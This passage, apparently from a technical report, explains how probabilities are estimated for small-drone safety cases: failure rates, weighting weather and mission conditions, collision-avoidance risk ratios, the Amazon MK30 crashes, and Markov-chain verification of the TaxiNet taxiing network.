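The table can also hold values between 0 and 1. If the drone in the battery example kept enough elevator control after 70 per cent of servo failures, the entry for a failed servo would be 0.3 and the probability of losing control would fall to about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. One event can influence several others. For example, cold weather could raise the failure probability of both batteries.

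This flexibility requires many more probabilities. An event with five possible causes, each either present or absent, needs 32 conditional probabilities. *System Safety Modeling of Alternative Geofencing Configurations for small UAS* (Luxhoj, 2016) modelled the risk that a ScanEagle, a drone of about 20 kg, would collide with a light aircraft while photographing a wind-farm site in Alaska. The network had 31 events and 264 entries in its probability tables. Because data on small drones were sparse, Luxhoj scaled these entries from earlier models built on expert judgement.

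The model gave a collision probability of 0.00007 for a two-hour mission. To check this, Luxhoj multiplied an accident rate of 1 per 1,000 hours by 3.6 per cent, the share of piloted-aircraft accidents that were collisions or near-collisions, and then by two hours. The result, 0.000072, is very close to the model's, but it depends on the accident rate used. Luxhoj also cites reported ScanEagle rates of 2.0 to 4.67 accidents per 1,000 hours, which earlier researchers had considered too pessimistic because they covered more than crashes. Those rates would have given between 0.00014 and 0.00034, so the agreement is weak support for the 264 entries.

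### Where failure rates come from

*Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023) lists three sources for a drone failure model: records of past failures, expert opinion, and component reliability data. Most existing models assume constant failure rates, although knowledge of how drones fail is limited.

For electronics, component data often come from handbooks such as the US military's MIL-HDBK-217, which adjusts a base rate for each type of part to reflect conditions such as temperature and vibration. Petritoli, Leccese and Ciani (2018), in *Reliability and Maintenance Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, took their operating environment from this handbook and their failure data from earlier research. Adding up the rates for each subsystem, they arrived at 30.23 failures per million hours for an average commercial drone. (Their table labels this "FIT", which normally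 means failures per billion hours, but the mean time between failures of about 33,000 hours confirms that the figure is per million.)

They also report that drones in service fail about once per 1,000 hours, about 33 times as often as they predicted for the commercial drone. Some of the gap may be due to crashes caused by operators or weather, which the prediction leaves out because it only adds up the failure rates of parts. They predicted a higher rate for a military drone, 51.30 failures per million hours, and attribute this to its complexity. ElSaid and colleagues cite an earlier finding that commercial-grade drone components fail two to three times as often as military-grade ones, so the commercial drone's lower predicted rate does not mean that consumer parts are better.

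In a bench test, ElSaid and colleagues had a servo repeat aileron movements from a ScanEagle's flight recorder against springs that imitated the force of the air. After about 360 hours and 393,313 recorded positions, the servo still worked, but its movements had drifted significantly from their starting values. The test used only one servo, and some of the drift may have come from the rig, because the copper wires linking the servo to the springs could stretch. The test also produced no failures from which to calculate a failure rate. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a constant failure rate is no higher than 10⁻⁴ per hour would take about 30,000 servo-hours without a failure.

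Few makers of small drones can collect that much evidence. ElSaid and colleagues note that suppliers often sell consumer parts with little or no liability and without the exhaustive testing usual for crewed aircraft. Project Altiscope had no exact component failure rates for individual drone models and expected battery data to be proprietary. Murtha adds that short design cycles encourage manufacturers to build and test instead of modelling reliability in detail. A maker with 50 drones, each flying 200 hours a year, would accumulate only 10,000 flight hours in a year, enough to expect one failure of a part with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the maker switched to a different servo, it would have to start collecting evidence again for the new part.

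The calculation is still useful with poor data, as long as it shows the uncertainty. Murtha uses evidence theory, in which experts can assign weight to a range of values instead of a single one. In the battery example, if the servo's failure rate could be anywhere from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ per hour, the probability of losing elevator control would lie between about 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻³. Murtha's method also compares the benefit of studying a part further with that of buying a better one or adding a spare.

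An uncertain failure rate for one part also makes the requirements for other parts uncertain. Giacomossi and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that a flight computer fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. To keep uncontrolled crashes below 10⁻⁷ per hour, a separate safety monitor must then catch more than 99.91 per cent of the computer's faults. If the computer's failure rate is 10⁻³ per hour, the requirement rises to 99.991 per cent, and if it is 10⁻⁵, the requirement falls to 99.1 per cent.

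### Rates measured in service

The US Air Force publishes some of the best records for large drones. Its unmanned aircraft had 2.91 serious mishaps per 100,000 flying hours in fiscal year 2023, the highest rate since 3.58 in 2016, according to Air Force Times. These appear to be Class A mishaps, which cost at least $2.5 million, destroy an aircraft, or cause a death or permanent total disability. The service counted four such mishaps in 2022, nine in 2023 and seven in 2024. With only nine mishaps, the underlying rate in 2023 could plausibly have been from 1.3 to 5.5 per 100,000 hours, so the rise may have been due to chance.

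Small drones fail much more often. The ScanEagle rates that Luxhoj cites come from a 2007 statement to a congressional subcommittee. *UAS Reliability and Risk Analysis* (Lum and Tsukada, 2016) estimates 0.1 system failures per hour for the Skywalker 1900, a small foam aircraft. The paper describes this estimate as conservative and based on the aircraft's flight history.

| Aircraft and event | Rate per flight hour | Probability on a two-hour mission | Source |
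|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial drone, predicted failures | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00006 | Petritoli and colleagues |
| US Air Force unmanned aircraft, serious mishaps, fiscal 2023 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.00006 | Air Force Times |
| Drones in general, observed failures | About 10⁻³ | 0.002 | Petritoli and colleagues |
| ScanEagle, accidents, 2007 | 2.0 to 4.7 × 10⁻³ | 0.004 to 0.009 | Luxhoj |
| Skywalker 1900, system failures | 0.1 | 0.18 | Lum and Tsukada |

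The rows count different events, but that is unlikely to explain a range of more than a thousandfold. The mishap rates can't be used as component failure rates, because they include mishaps caused by human error and weather and leave out every fault that the crew or a backup handled.

Old records can also overstate the failure rate of a design that has since improved. ElSaid and colleagues cite a study in which the Global Hawk's failure rate fell by 42 per cent between 2001 and 2006, and the Predator's by more than 48 per cent between 1998 and 2006.

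### What the list of faults leaves out

Servos of the same model wear out at different ages, but software has no time to failure in this sense. Every copy of a program contains the same design errors and will fail in the same way if it receives the same inputs in the same state. A failure rate for software would measure how often the situations that trigger these errors arise, so it would change with the route, the weather and the traffic.

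Giacomossi and colleagues accordingly assign failure rates to hardware and development assurance levels to software. But they also use a software error rate when they argue that the monitor makes errors in the swarm-coordination software tolerable, multiplying that rate by the fraction of errors the monitor misses. If the monitor misses 9 in 10,000, the product stays below their 10⁻⁷ threshold only if the software makes fewer than about one such error every 9,000 hours.

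In the calculation by Perez and colleagues, errors in the autonomy software lower the coverage probability only if the simulation includes the situations that trigger them. The calculation can entirely miss errors in the software inside a battery or sensor if the simulator replaces that component with a model.

Parts can also fail partially or intermittently. *Dependability of UAV-Based Networks and Computing Systems* (2025) gives the example of a satellite receiver that reports the wrong position and sends the drone off course. ElSaid and colleagues cite NASA tests of more than 30 combinations of off-the-shelf parts, in which over 60 per cent had problems such as jitter, control resets or overheating. A tester could add such faults to the list, but each needs its own probability and test runs. Adding a drifting and a jittering state for each of the four servos in the surf-monitoring example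 would raise the number of combinations from 15 to 39. Records may also undercount intermittent faults, since they can disappear before anyone inspects the part.

Maintenance errors don't fit the definition of a mission fault, because the condition T > t excludes faults already present at take-off, such as a loose bolt or a badly calibrated compass. Project Altiscope has a separate branch for maintenance, which covers mechanics who skip procedures or overlook loose parts. Human error in general may matter more as an aircraft type matures. Lum and Tsukada cite a study of Predator mishaps in which human error became the main risk after engineers had fixed the system failures of the first several years.

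An estimate that assumes every component works at take-off omits undetected faults. Suppose a backup servo fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour and mechanics check it only every 100 flight hours. The probability that it has failed before take-off, averaged over those 100 hours, is about 0.005, which is 25 times the probability that it fails during a two-hour mission.

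## How likely each weather, traffic and mission condition is

The probability of a 20-knot wind depends on the place, the season and the job, although a servo may fail about as often in one place as in another. The operating envelope describes only the flying that an approval would permit, so to calculate the result for a mission, an applicant has to turn it into a list of conditions with a probability for each. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) defines the operational design domain in this form, as an exhaustive list of conditions and their expected proportions. Its examples for an autonomous aircraft include location, weather, time of day and type of runway.

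They also want the test set to include rare cases, weighted by how likely they are in operation. A tester can therefore run every condition equally often and apply the weights afterwards. In the surf-monitoring example, each wind condition had the same number of runs. The three horizontal-position results average 0.778 without weights and 0.760 with them.

### From weather records to probabilities

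The weather probabilities that Perez and colleagues call for can largely be estimated by counting past observations. Suppose a coastal station has recorded the wind every hour for ten winters. If the operator flies only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., only the readings from those hours count. Eight readings a day over ten 90-day winters make 7,200. If 1,800 of them are closer to 20 knots than to any other wind-speed category, the 20-knot condition has a probability of 0.25.

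The estimate is less precise than one from 7,200 independent readings, because a gale can last all day and its hourly readings are not independent. Small counting errors have little effect on this index, though. An error of five percentage points in the share of 20-knot winds would change the horizontal figure by only about 0.016. The height of the instrument may matter more, because weather stations usually measure wind 10 m above open ground, and a drone cruising at 100 m will usually meet stronger wind.

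Mean wind speed also doesn't describe gusts. Each wind condition in the example combined a mean speed with a turbulence spectrum, which describes how the gusts' energy is divided between slow and quick changes. The simulator can then generate different random gusts for each run with the same statistical properties. Perez and colleagues cite a NASA handbook on natural environments for the spectrum. A general model may underestimate turbulence behind a cliff or a row of buildings, so an applicant who plans to fly there needs a separate condition, preferably based on local measurements.

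The formula gives each mission a single weather condition, so a flight that takes off in 10 knots of wind and returns in 20 does not fit any row. Splitting the mission into phases could fix this. Perez and colleagues suggest testing take-off, climb, approach and landing separately, each with its own weather and faults, although their reason is to save simulator time.

### Light, terrain, lost links and the mix of missions

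The number of combinations grows quickly with each added condition. Three wind conditions, three levels of visibility, day or night, and three kinds of terrain make 54 combinations. The five fault states from the example raise that to 270, and testing each combination 100 times would take 27,000 runs instead of 1,500.

Each combination of conditions also needs its own probability, which the applicant can't safely get by multiplying the probabilities of the individual conditions. Suppose 10 per cent of flying hours are rainy and 10 per cent are windy. Multiplying gives 1 per cent for both, but if half the rainy hours are also windy, the true figure is 5 per cent. For fog and strong wind, multiplying would give too high a figure, because they seldom occur together. The applicant can instead count the hours in which both conditions occurred, which requires records that include both.

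Lost communication links are harder to classify. Perez and colleagues list them among the faults, but a working radio can lose contact when the aircraft is behind a hill. If the link is lost on 1 mission in 1,000 over open water and 1 in 50 in a valley, an operator that flies a tenth of its missions in the valley and the rest over water will lose it on about 3 missions in 1,000. The operator's choice of routes affects this figure more than the radio's failure rate does.

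One way to handle such differences is to carry out the calculation for each type of mission m and then average over the mix:

P(Sᵢ) = Σₘ P(m) × P(Sᵢ | m).

Here P(Sᵢ | m) is the measure of robust autonomy computed with the weather and fault probabilities for that type of mission.

### The same aircraft in different winds

The published results for each wind condition, already averaged over the servo faults, are enough to show how much the mission matters. In the table below, only the first set of weights comes from Perez and colleagues. The other two are illustrative and don't describe any real site.

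| Mix of winds | 0 knots | 10 knots | 20 knots | Probability of staying within 5 m horizontally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result in each wind | 0.981 | 0.830 | 0.524 | |
| Published weights | 0.0909 | 0.6364 | 0.2727 | 0.76 |
| Sheltered site (illustrative) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Exposed site (illustrative) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

For the exposed site, the sum is

0.981 × 0.05 + 0.830 × 0.35 + 0.524 × 0.60 = 0.654.

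The aircraft, its software and its servos are the same in every row, but the aircraft would miss its tolerance on about 35 approaches in 100 at the exposed site and 13 in 100 at the sheltered one. If an operator flew 70 per cent of its missions at the sheltered site and the rest at the exposed one, the overall probability of staying within tolerance would be 0.81, which differs from the probability at either site. A certificate that gave a probability for the aircraft alone would therefore be incomplete.

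Reweighting needs no new simulation, so assessing a second mission takes little extra computation. It assumes that a 10-knot wind at the new site is like the 10-knot wind in the simulator, with similar turbulence. The result also can't fall outside the range of the original rows, so the horizontal figure will be between 0.524 and 0.981 for any mix of these three winds.

### How testers model other aircraft

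To test collision avoidance, testers use an encounter model, a statistical model of how aircraft move when they are close to each other. A single fault called "other aircraft present" would be too crude, because an aircraft crossing ahead and one descending from behind call for different manoeuvres. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers build and use an encounter model.

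Researchers start by searching recorded traffic for encounters and extracting variables such as altitude and speed. For the models that preceded ACAS X, a new family of collision avoidance systems, they had nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

Next, modelers fit one probability distribution to all the variables together, because the variables depend on each other. Aircraft at higher altitudes tend to fly faster, for example, so a model that drew altitude and speed separately would produce too many fast aircraft near the ground. Modelers usually do this with two Bayesian networks, one for the probabilities of the starting positions and speeds and one for the probabilities of the changes from one moment to the next.

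To create an encounter, the computer draws a starting state from the first network and uses the second to move both aircraft forward step by step. The tester then simulates the avoidance system in many encounters and counts the near mid-air collisions, usually defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The model also has to suit the traffic. A correlated model generates the two aircraft's paths together, because an air traffic controller who turns one aircraft may be reacting to the other. An uncorrelated model generates each path independently, because it represents aircraft that fly by sight without a controller coordinating them. MIT Lincoln Laboratory published an uncorrelated model in 2008 and the second version of its correlated model in 2018. The laboratory's *Applicability and Surrogacy of Uncorrelated Airspace Encounter Models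 at Low Altitudes* (2021) cites both reports and concerns the airspace where small drones fly.

Other uncorrelated models cover gliders, balloons, air-ambulance helicopters and small drones. For new types of aircraft there may be too little data to fit a model, and Katz and colleagues accept that researchers must then rely on expert knowledge. That reliance is a weakness for delivery drones and air taxis, because there is no data yet on what their traffic will look like.

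*A Unified Airspace Risk Management Framework for UAS Operations* (2022) derives the collision probability for a predicted conflict from errors in communication, navigation and surveillance, instead of modelling typical encounters. An engineer can also reverse the calculation to find how accurate the equipment must be for a tolerable collision probability. But because the method starts from a predicted conflict, an applicant would still need to know how often conflicts arise.

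### The risk ratio

The usual summary of such a test is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with the system ÷ probability without it.

The tester runs the same encounters with and without the system. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 encounters end in a near collision without it. With it, 100 of those 1,000 still do, and the system's own manoeuvres cause 25 new near collisions. The risk ratio is 125/1,000, or 0.125. A ratio above 1 would mean that the system caused more near collisions than it prevented.

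Airliners now carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. In earlier simulations cited by Katz and colleagues, it cut the risk by a factor of about 8 (a risk ratio of about 0.13) when one aircraft had it, and by about 62 (a risk ratio of about 0.016) when both had it and followed its advice. It is therefore nearly eight times as effective when the other aircraft also carries it, which the buyer does not control. TCAS also depends on the other aircraft having a transponder, a radio that answers its signals. Gliders and ultralights may have none, so if half the dangerous encounters were with aircraft lacking transponders, the risk ratio could not fall below 0.5.

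ACAS X is the successor to TCAS. ACAS Xa is meant for airliners, while Xu and sXu are for unmanned aircraft. It looks up the best manoeuvre in a table computed in advance rather than following hand-written rules. The computation assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random, following a bell curve. Radar-based encounter models don't use this assumption, so testing the system on encounters sampled from them can show whether the assumption makes it perform badly in realistic traffic.

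*Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) lists several encounter sets that researchers have used to evaluate ACAS X variants. One comes from a correlated model built on the nine months of radar data. Another covers an aircraft that hovers while others loiter, pass through, land or take off nearby. A good result on the first set would be little evidence that a variant works well for a drone that spends much of its time hovering.

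Some test sets are deliberately unrepresentative. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) used 1,000 encounters in which both aircraft flew straight and would nearly collide if neither took action. The risk ratio is then the number of near collisions divided by 1,000. This compares designs efficiently, but real aircraft turn and climb, so the ratio may not hold in service. Encounters designed to trigger avoidance manoeuvres may also be unsuitable for testing whether a drone keeps well clear of other traffic, according to *Method to Characterize Potential UAS Encounters Using Open Source Data* (2019).

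Even an accurate risk ratio doesn't show how often near collisions will happen, because it leaves out how often dangerous encounters arise. Suppose that, without the system, one near collision would happen every 10,000 flight hours in the countryside and every 1,000 near a busy airfield. A risk ratio of 0.125 would reduce these rates to one every 80,000 hours and one every 8,000. An applicant could quote the same ratio for both places, although the remaining risk near the airfield is ten times as high.

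### Categories that are too coarse

Grouping conditions makes the calculation manageable but can hide bad results. The horizontal figure falls from 0.830 in a 10-knot wind to 0.524 in a 20-knot wind. If the decline is linear, the figure is about 0.71 at 14 knots. A tester who counted every wind from 5 to 15 knots as "10 knots" would assign the aircraft 0.83 even at a site where the wind usually blows at 14 knots.

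A dangerous combination of conditions within a category may hardly affect the average. Suppose 2 per cent of missions in 20-knot winds approach from behind a cliff, where the aircraft always leaves its path. These make up about half a per cent of all missions under the published weights, but if an operator's landing site is behind the cliff, the aircraft would leave its path on every mission in such winds. Finer categories would reveal the problem only if someone suspected that the cliff mattered.

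### The MK30 crashes

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's autonomous MK30 delivery drones crashed at a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the first drone had dropped its package and was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet. Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet.

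Bloomberg, which had reviewed NTSB documents, reported that the drones were flying in light rain when false readings from their lidar, which measures height with laser pulses, caused the software to register a landing. A recent software update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. The previous model, the MK27, also had two switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground, and it confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It called the reporting misleading, and said that it had found other ways to replicate the switches' function and that the new drone was safer than its predecessors.

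Whether it rained is disputed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the NTSB's summary record, gives the weather as "VMC" (visual meteorological conditions), which means that visibility and distance from cloud were good enough to fly by sight. That is possible in light rain. The stated probable cause, an improper altitude indication from a recent software update, does not mention rain.

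If it was raining, the crashes show that a calculation can miss a danger by leaving out a condition. One that sorted weather only by wind and visibility would have classed this flight as easy. Suppose the updated software failed on half of its flights in light rain and on no others. It would fail on 1 flight in 200 where 1 per cent of flights meet such rain, and on 1 in 20 where 10 per cent do. Trials in a desert, where light rain is rare, could easily miss a fault that would soon appear in Michigan.

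If the weather was dry, a better list of weather conditions would not have helped. On either account, the update changed how the aircraft behaved, so coverage probabilities measured with the old software no longer applied, even if every weather probability was correct. The crashes can't be used to estimate a failure rate for deliveries, because Amazon was testing the upgrade on a closed range.

### Conditions missing from the list

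Dust is a clearer example, because Amazon reported the problem. After flying the MK30 in the Arizona desert, the company found that dust could interfere with the drone's altitude readings. It said inaccurate readings were extremely rare, but it paused commercial flights in January 2025 and resumed them in April, after the FAA approved changes to the altitude-sensing system.

Obstacles caused other accidents. In October 2025 two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. FLYING reports that the first was flying at its planned altitude of about 200 feet and that the crane's boom can reach about 300. A map of permanent obstacles would not normally include a construction crane. The next month an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's garden, and made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". That flight would be a failure under an index of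 mission completion but might be a success under an index of safe landing.

A tester can allow for unknown conditions by adding a row called "anything else" and assuming the worst. If 1 per cent of missions fall in that row, the horizontal figure of 0.760 changes to between 0.752 and 0.762, depending on how the aircraft performs. That change hardly matters for a position tolerance, but for rare and serious outcomes the extra row can add more risk than all the others combined. Suppose the limit for losing the aircraft is 1 mission in 100,000. If an unlisted condition arises on 1 mission in 1,000 and destroys the aircraft one time in ten, it alone causes ten times as many losses as the limit allows.

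### When operators or conditions change

The applicant states the mix of conditions, but the operator decides when to fly. An aerial photographer might cancel in strong wind, while a delivery company with a backlog might fly up to the permitted limit. A maximum wind speed excludes some conditions but does not limit how often the aircraft flies in the rest. If an authority required a horizontal figure of at least 0.80 and the other two winds kept their published proportions, the aircraft could make no more than about 15 per cent of its approaches in 20-knot winds. The authority would need the operator's flight logs, as well as a rule in the manual, to enforce that limit.

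Traffic changes too, usually more slowly. The design of TCAS reflects the traffic densities and aircraft performance of the 1990s. As traffic grew, it began to give many unnecessary alerts, especially near busy airports. Katz and colleagues add that even small changes to its rules need extensive analysis before approval, which makes the system hard to update as traffic changes.

Drone operators can change their conditions much faster. Amazon began commercial flights of its MK30 drone in November 2024 in Tolleson and in College Station, Texas. A year later it had left College Station and started flying in Waco and the Detroit suburb of Pontiac. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* reports that delivery firms are expanding ahead of the FAA's planned Part 108 rule for such flights. On 20 November 2026 an MK30 taking off in Huntington Woods, also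 near Detroit, hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage and got tangled in power lines. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) reports that the FAA is investigating.

Weather weights drawn up for Arizona and Texas in 2024 would have included very little snow. Operators can correct outdated weights by logging the conditions they meet and repeating the calculation. If the share of 20-knot winds in the surf-monitoring example rose from 27 to 40 per cent, the horizontal figure would fall from 0.76 to 0.72. Recalculating works only for conditions that the tester has already simulated. The example has no results for snow or overhead cables, so an operator moving somewhere with both would need new test runs.

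## How well the autonomy decides in each condition

Every condition on the list needs its own coverage probability (the chance of staying within limits). One way to estimate it is to treat the autonomy as a black box, fly it through the condition many times and count the successes. The other is to measure how often parts of the autonomy make mistakes, build a probabilistic model of how those mistakes move the aircraft, and compute the coverage probability from the model. Researchers have tried both on TaxiNet, an experimental neural network that Boeing developed to keep an aircraft on a taxiway's centreline.

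### Flying the software through scenarios

Perez and colleagues proposed hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real flight computer flies a simulated aircraft using simulated sensor readings. The tester needs no access to the code, and the results include the effects of processor delays and software interactions that nobody thought to model.

TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing. A separate controller then steers. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes a black-box test of the two together in simulation. For each run, a program chose a time between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. and a type of cloud. One run in three had rain. The aircraft started up to 8 m to either side of the centreline, pointing up to 30° away from it. It met the requirement to settle near the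 centreline in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

With that many runs, chance could move the 9.1 per cent by only about one percentage point either way. But the figure applies only to that mix of starting positions, and few aircraft begin taxiing 8 m off the centreline. The count also did not show why the aircraft left the runway, so the researchers had to analyse the recorded runs separately.

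Time also limits testing. An actual flight computer normally runs in real time, so 4,000 two-minute runs would occupy a test rig for about 133 hours. If the manufacturer then changed the controller, the tester would have to repeat them.

### Computing the result from the network's mistakes

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used a model to compute the probability that an aircraft guided by TaxiNet would leave the taxiway, without operating the aircraft. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network misestimates the aircraft's position. They measured these error rates on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing.

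The taxiway is divided into five bands. The centre band extends 1.6 m to each side of the centreline, the left and right bands extend from 1.6 m to 4.8 m, and the two far bands extend from 4.8 m to 8 m. Beyond 8 m, the aircraft is off the taxiway. Each row below represents one band and gives the probabilities of the network's possible readings when the aircraft is really in that band.

| Actual band | Images | Reads far left | Reads left | Reads centre | Reads right | Reads far right |
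|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 398 | 0.254 | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0 | 0 |
| Left | 2,693 | 0.004 | 0.368 | 0.627 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Centre | 4,084 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Right | 3,304 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.658 | 0.002 |
| Far right | 629 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.404 | 0.356 |

They did the same for heading, with three classes: straight (within about 12° of the centreline), pointing left and pointing right. The network recognises a left heading 95.7 per cent of the time, a straight one 67.5 per cent and a right one 51.6 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference between left and right. Overall, the network puts the aircraft in the correct band in 62.39 per cent of images and in the correct heading class in 69.99 per cent.

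The next step is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Here a state is a band and a heading. For each state, the chain adds up the probabilities of all the readings that would make the controller steer the aircraft into a particular next state:

P(next state s′ | state s) = Σ P(reading y | state s), over every reading y that leads to s′.

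Take an aircraft in the centre band and pointing straight. The controller orders it to continue straight after three pairs of readings: centre and straight, left and pointing right, or right and pointing left. The probability of that command is

0.842 × 0.675 + 0.010 × 0.021 + 0.148 × 0.304 = 0.614.

Otherwise the aircraft makes a needless turn, to the right with probability 0.266 and to the left with probability 0.121. The quickest way off the taxiway is to turn right and then fail to correct twice. The aircraft moves into the right band, then the far right band, then off the edge, with probability

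0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.009.

The equivalent route on the left has a probability of less than 0.0001, because the network nearly always detects when the aircraft is pointing left.

Păsăreanu and colleagues published their results as plots, but their transition probabilities are enough to repeat the calculation. Starting on the centreline and pointing straight, the aircraft leaves the taxiway within ten moves with probability 0.079. It turns more than 35° from the centreline, which they count as a separate failure, with probability 0.096.

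The tests also included a check that rejects an image if the activity inside the network matches patterns associated with large errors. The system then takes another image, and it stops trying after ten rejections in a row. The check passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the correct band | 62.39% | 65.78% |
| Images with the correct heading class | 69.99% | 76% |
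| Probability of leaving the taxiway within ten moves | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Probability of turning too far within ten moves | 0.096 | 0.045 |

Păsăreanu and colleagues ran this kind of calculation for 30 time steps in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, and it can be rerun for a changed controller without new images. However, the model of the aircraft is crude. One wrong command can move the aircraft across a whole band and change its heading class at the same time, and the model does not specify how many seconds or metres a move represents. The 0.079 is therefore useful for comparing designs but is a poor guide to how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

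### Why accuracy on images does not settle safety

The computed chance of leaving the taxiway in ten moves is about 8 per cent, even though the network misjudges the aircraft's band in nearly four images out of ten. Many mistakes have no effect because the controller gives the same command for "right" and "far right", and likewise for "left" and "far left". Counting each pair as one reading would raise the position accuracy from 62 to 66 per cent without changing the aircraft's behaviour. The aircraft can also recover from a mistake if the network classifies the next image correctly.

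The image check, by contrast, adds only 3.4 percentage points to position accuracy and 6 to heading accuracy, but cuts the chance of leaving the taxiway by about 40 per cent. That chance depends on which mistakes the network makes and where. Most of the computed departures from the taxiway pass through the far right band, but only 6 per cent of the test images come from there, so an improvement in that band would hardly affect the average accuracy.

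Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, separate these questions for a similar taxiing system. They treat sensor accuracy as a property of the component, and staying within a set distance of the centreline and not veering off the runway as properties of the whole aircraft. They also warn that learned components may receive images unlike those used in training. A network's own errors can cause this by steering the aircraft to the edge of a taxiway when most of its training images show the middle.

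Accuracy also depends on the images. In *SAVER* (2024), a version of TaxiNet steered a simulated Cessna 208B at 5 m/s, with random noise added to every pixel. The aircraft started 5 m from the centreline and had 100 m to correct its position. Its probability of getting within 1 m of the centreline was below 90 per cent. The test used a different controller and requirement, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the Markov chain.

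### Errors that last from one frame to the next

In the simple chain, the chance that the network misreads an image depends only on the aircraft's band and heading, regardless of whether it misread the previous image. In reality, the cause of an error often persists. A camera looking into a low sun will usually still be looking into it a tenth of a second later.

The effect is very large when a failure requires several errors in a row. Suppose glare makes the network misread 1 frame in 100, and five consecutive misreadings take the aircraft off the taxiway. If the errors were independent, the probability that any given five consecutive frames were all misread would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If the glare instead came in patches lasting 50 frames, the network's accuracy would still be 99 per cent, but the probability would be 0.01 × 46/50, or nearly 1 per cent.

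The same assumption makes the image check look better than it is. If each image had an independent 17.9 per cent chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row would occur about three times in 100 million. If whatever spoiled the first image also spoiled the next nine, the system would give up nearly 18 per cent of the time.

*The missing link* (2021) describes the same gap in automated driving. The perception component works frame by frame, but the hazard comes from a sequence of misperceptions, such as repeated errors in locating an oncoming car that lead to a wrong estimate of its speed. The proposed safety argument therefore needs a separate expression to link performance on single frames to the hazard, and that expression can change with conditions such as rain.

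Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measured the effect of lasting conditions on TaxiNet. They split Boeing's images into bright and dark. The network classified heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of the bright images but 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They then built a separate chain for each condition and ran the chains for two stretches of 20 steps. The results below give the worst-case probability of either failure for an aircraft with at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the centreline and pointing straight.

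| Lighting | Probability of failure in 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row is the simple version. Its failure probability happens to be close to the average for the two lighting conditions. The accuracies imply that about 57 per cent of the images were dark, and if runs were wholly bright or wholly dark in those proportions, about 33 per cent would fail. But the last row's figure is ten times too high for an operator that taxies only in bright light and far too low for one that taxies only in the dark. The coverage formula can include the two lighting conditions as separate rows, each with its own weight. If 10 per cent of runs were dark and the lighting did not change during a run, the probability of failure would be 0.1 × 0.551 + 0.9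 × 0.030, or 0.082.

Watson and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of failure for an operator that can't predict when the light will change. If the probability of failure on each stretch is at most ε, whatever the lighting and whichever allowed state the last stretch ended in, then the probability of failure over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The smallest ε they report for any mix of light and dark is 0.306, which gives a limit of 84 per cent over five stretches. They advise treating all these high figures with caution because the model is so simplified.

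The figures also depend on how errors in position and heading are correlated. The 2023 chain treats them as independent, and running it for 40 moves gives a failure probability of nearly 0.6, about twice the 0.307 in the table. Watson and colleagues measured the two errors jointly, which probably explains some of the difference. Within each lighting condition, their chain still draws each step's error independently of the last, so a lasting source of error, such as a worn patch of paint or a smear on the lens, would need its own condition.

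### What the 2025 and 2026 methods add

Error rates measured on a finite set of images are uncertain, and they may not hold at another airport. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao et al., 2025) addresses both problems with one method.

They first replace each error rate with a confidence interval. TaxiNet's 0.675 for a straight heading was estimated from 7,035 images, so a 95 per cent interval would be about 0.66 to 0.69. With only 200 images, it would be about 0.61 to 0.74. A program then searches the intervals for the combination of values that makes the system least safe, and reports the probability of success in that worst case. Păsăreanu and colleagues had also computed confidence intervals, but their tool could not analyse more than four time steps within two hours.

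The second part of the method tests whether the model still applies. The tester collects new data where the system will operate and computes the probability that the error rates there fall inside the original intervals. The outcome is a minimum probability of success if the model holds, and a degree of confidence that it does.

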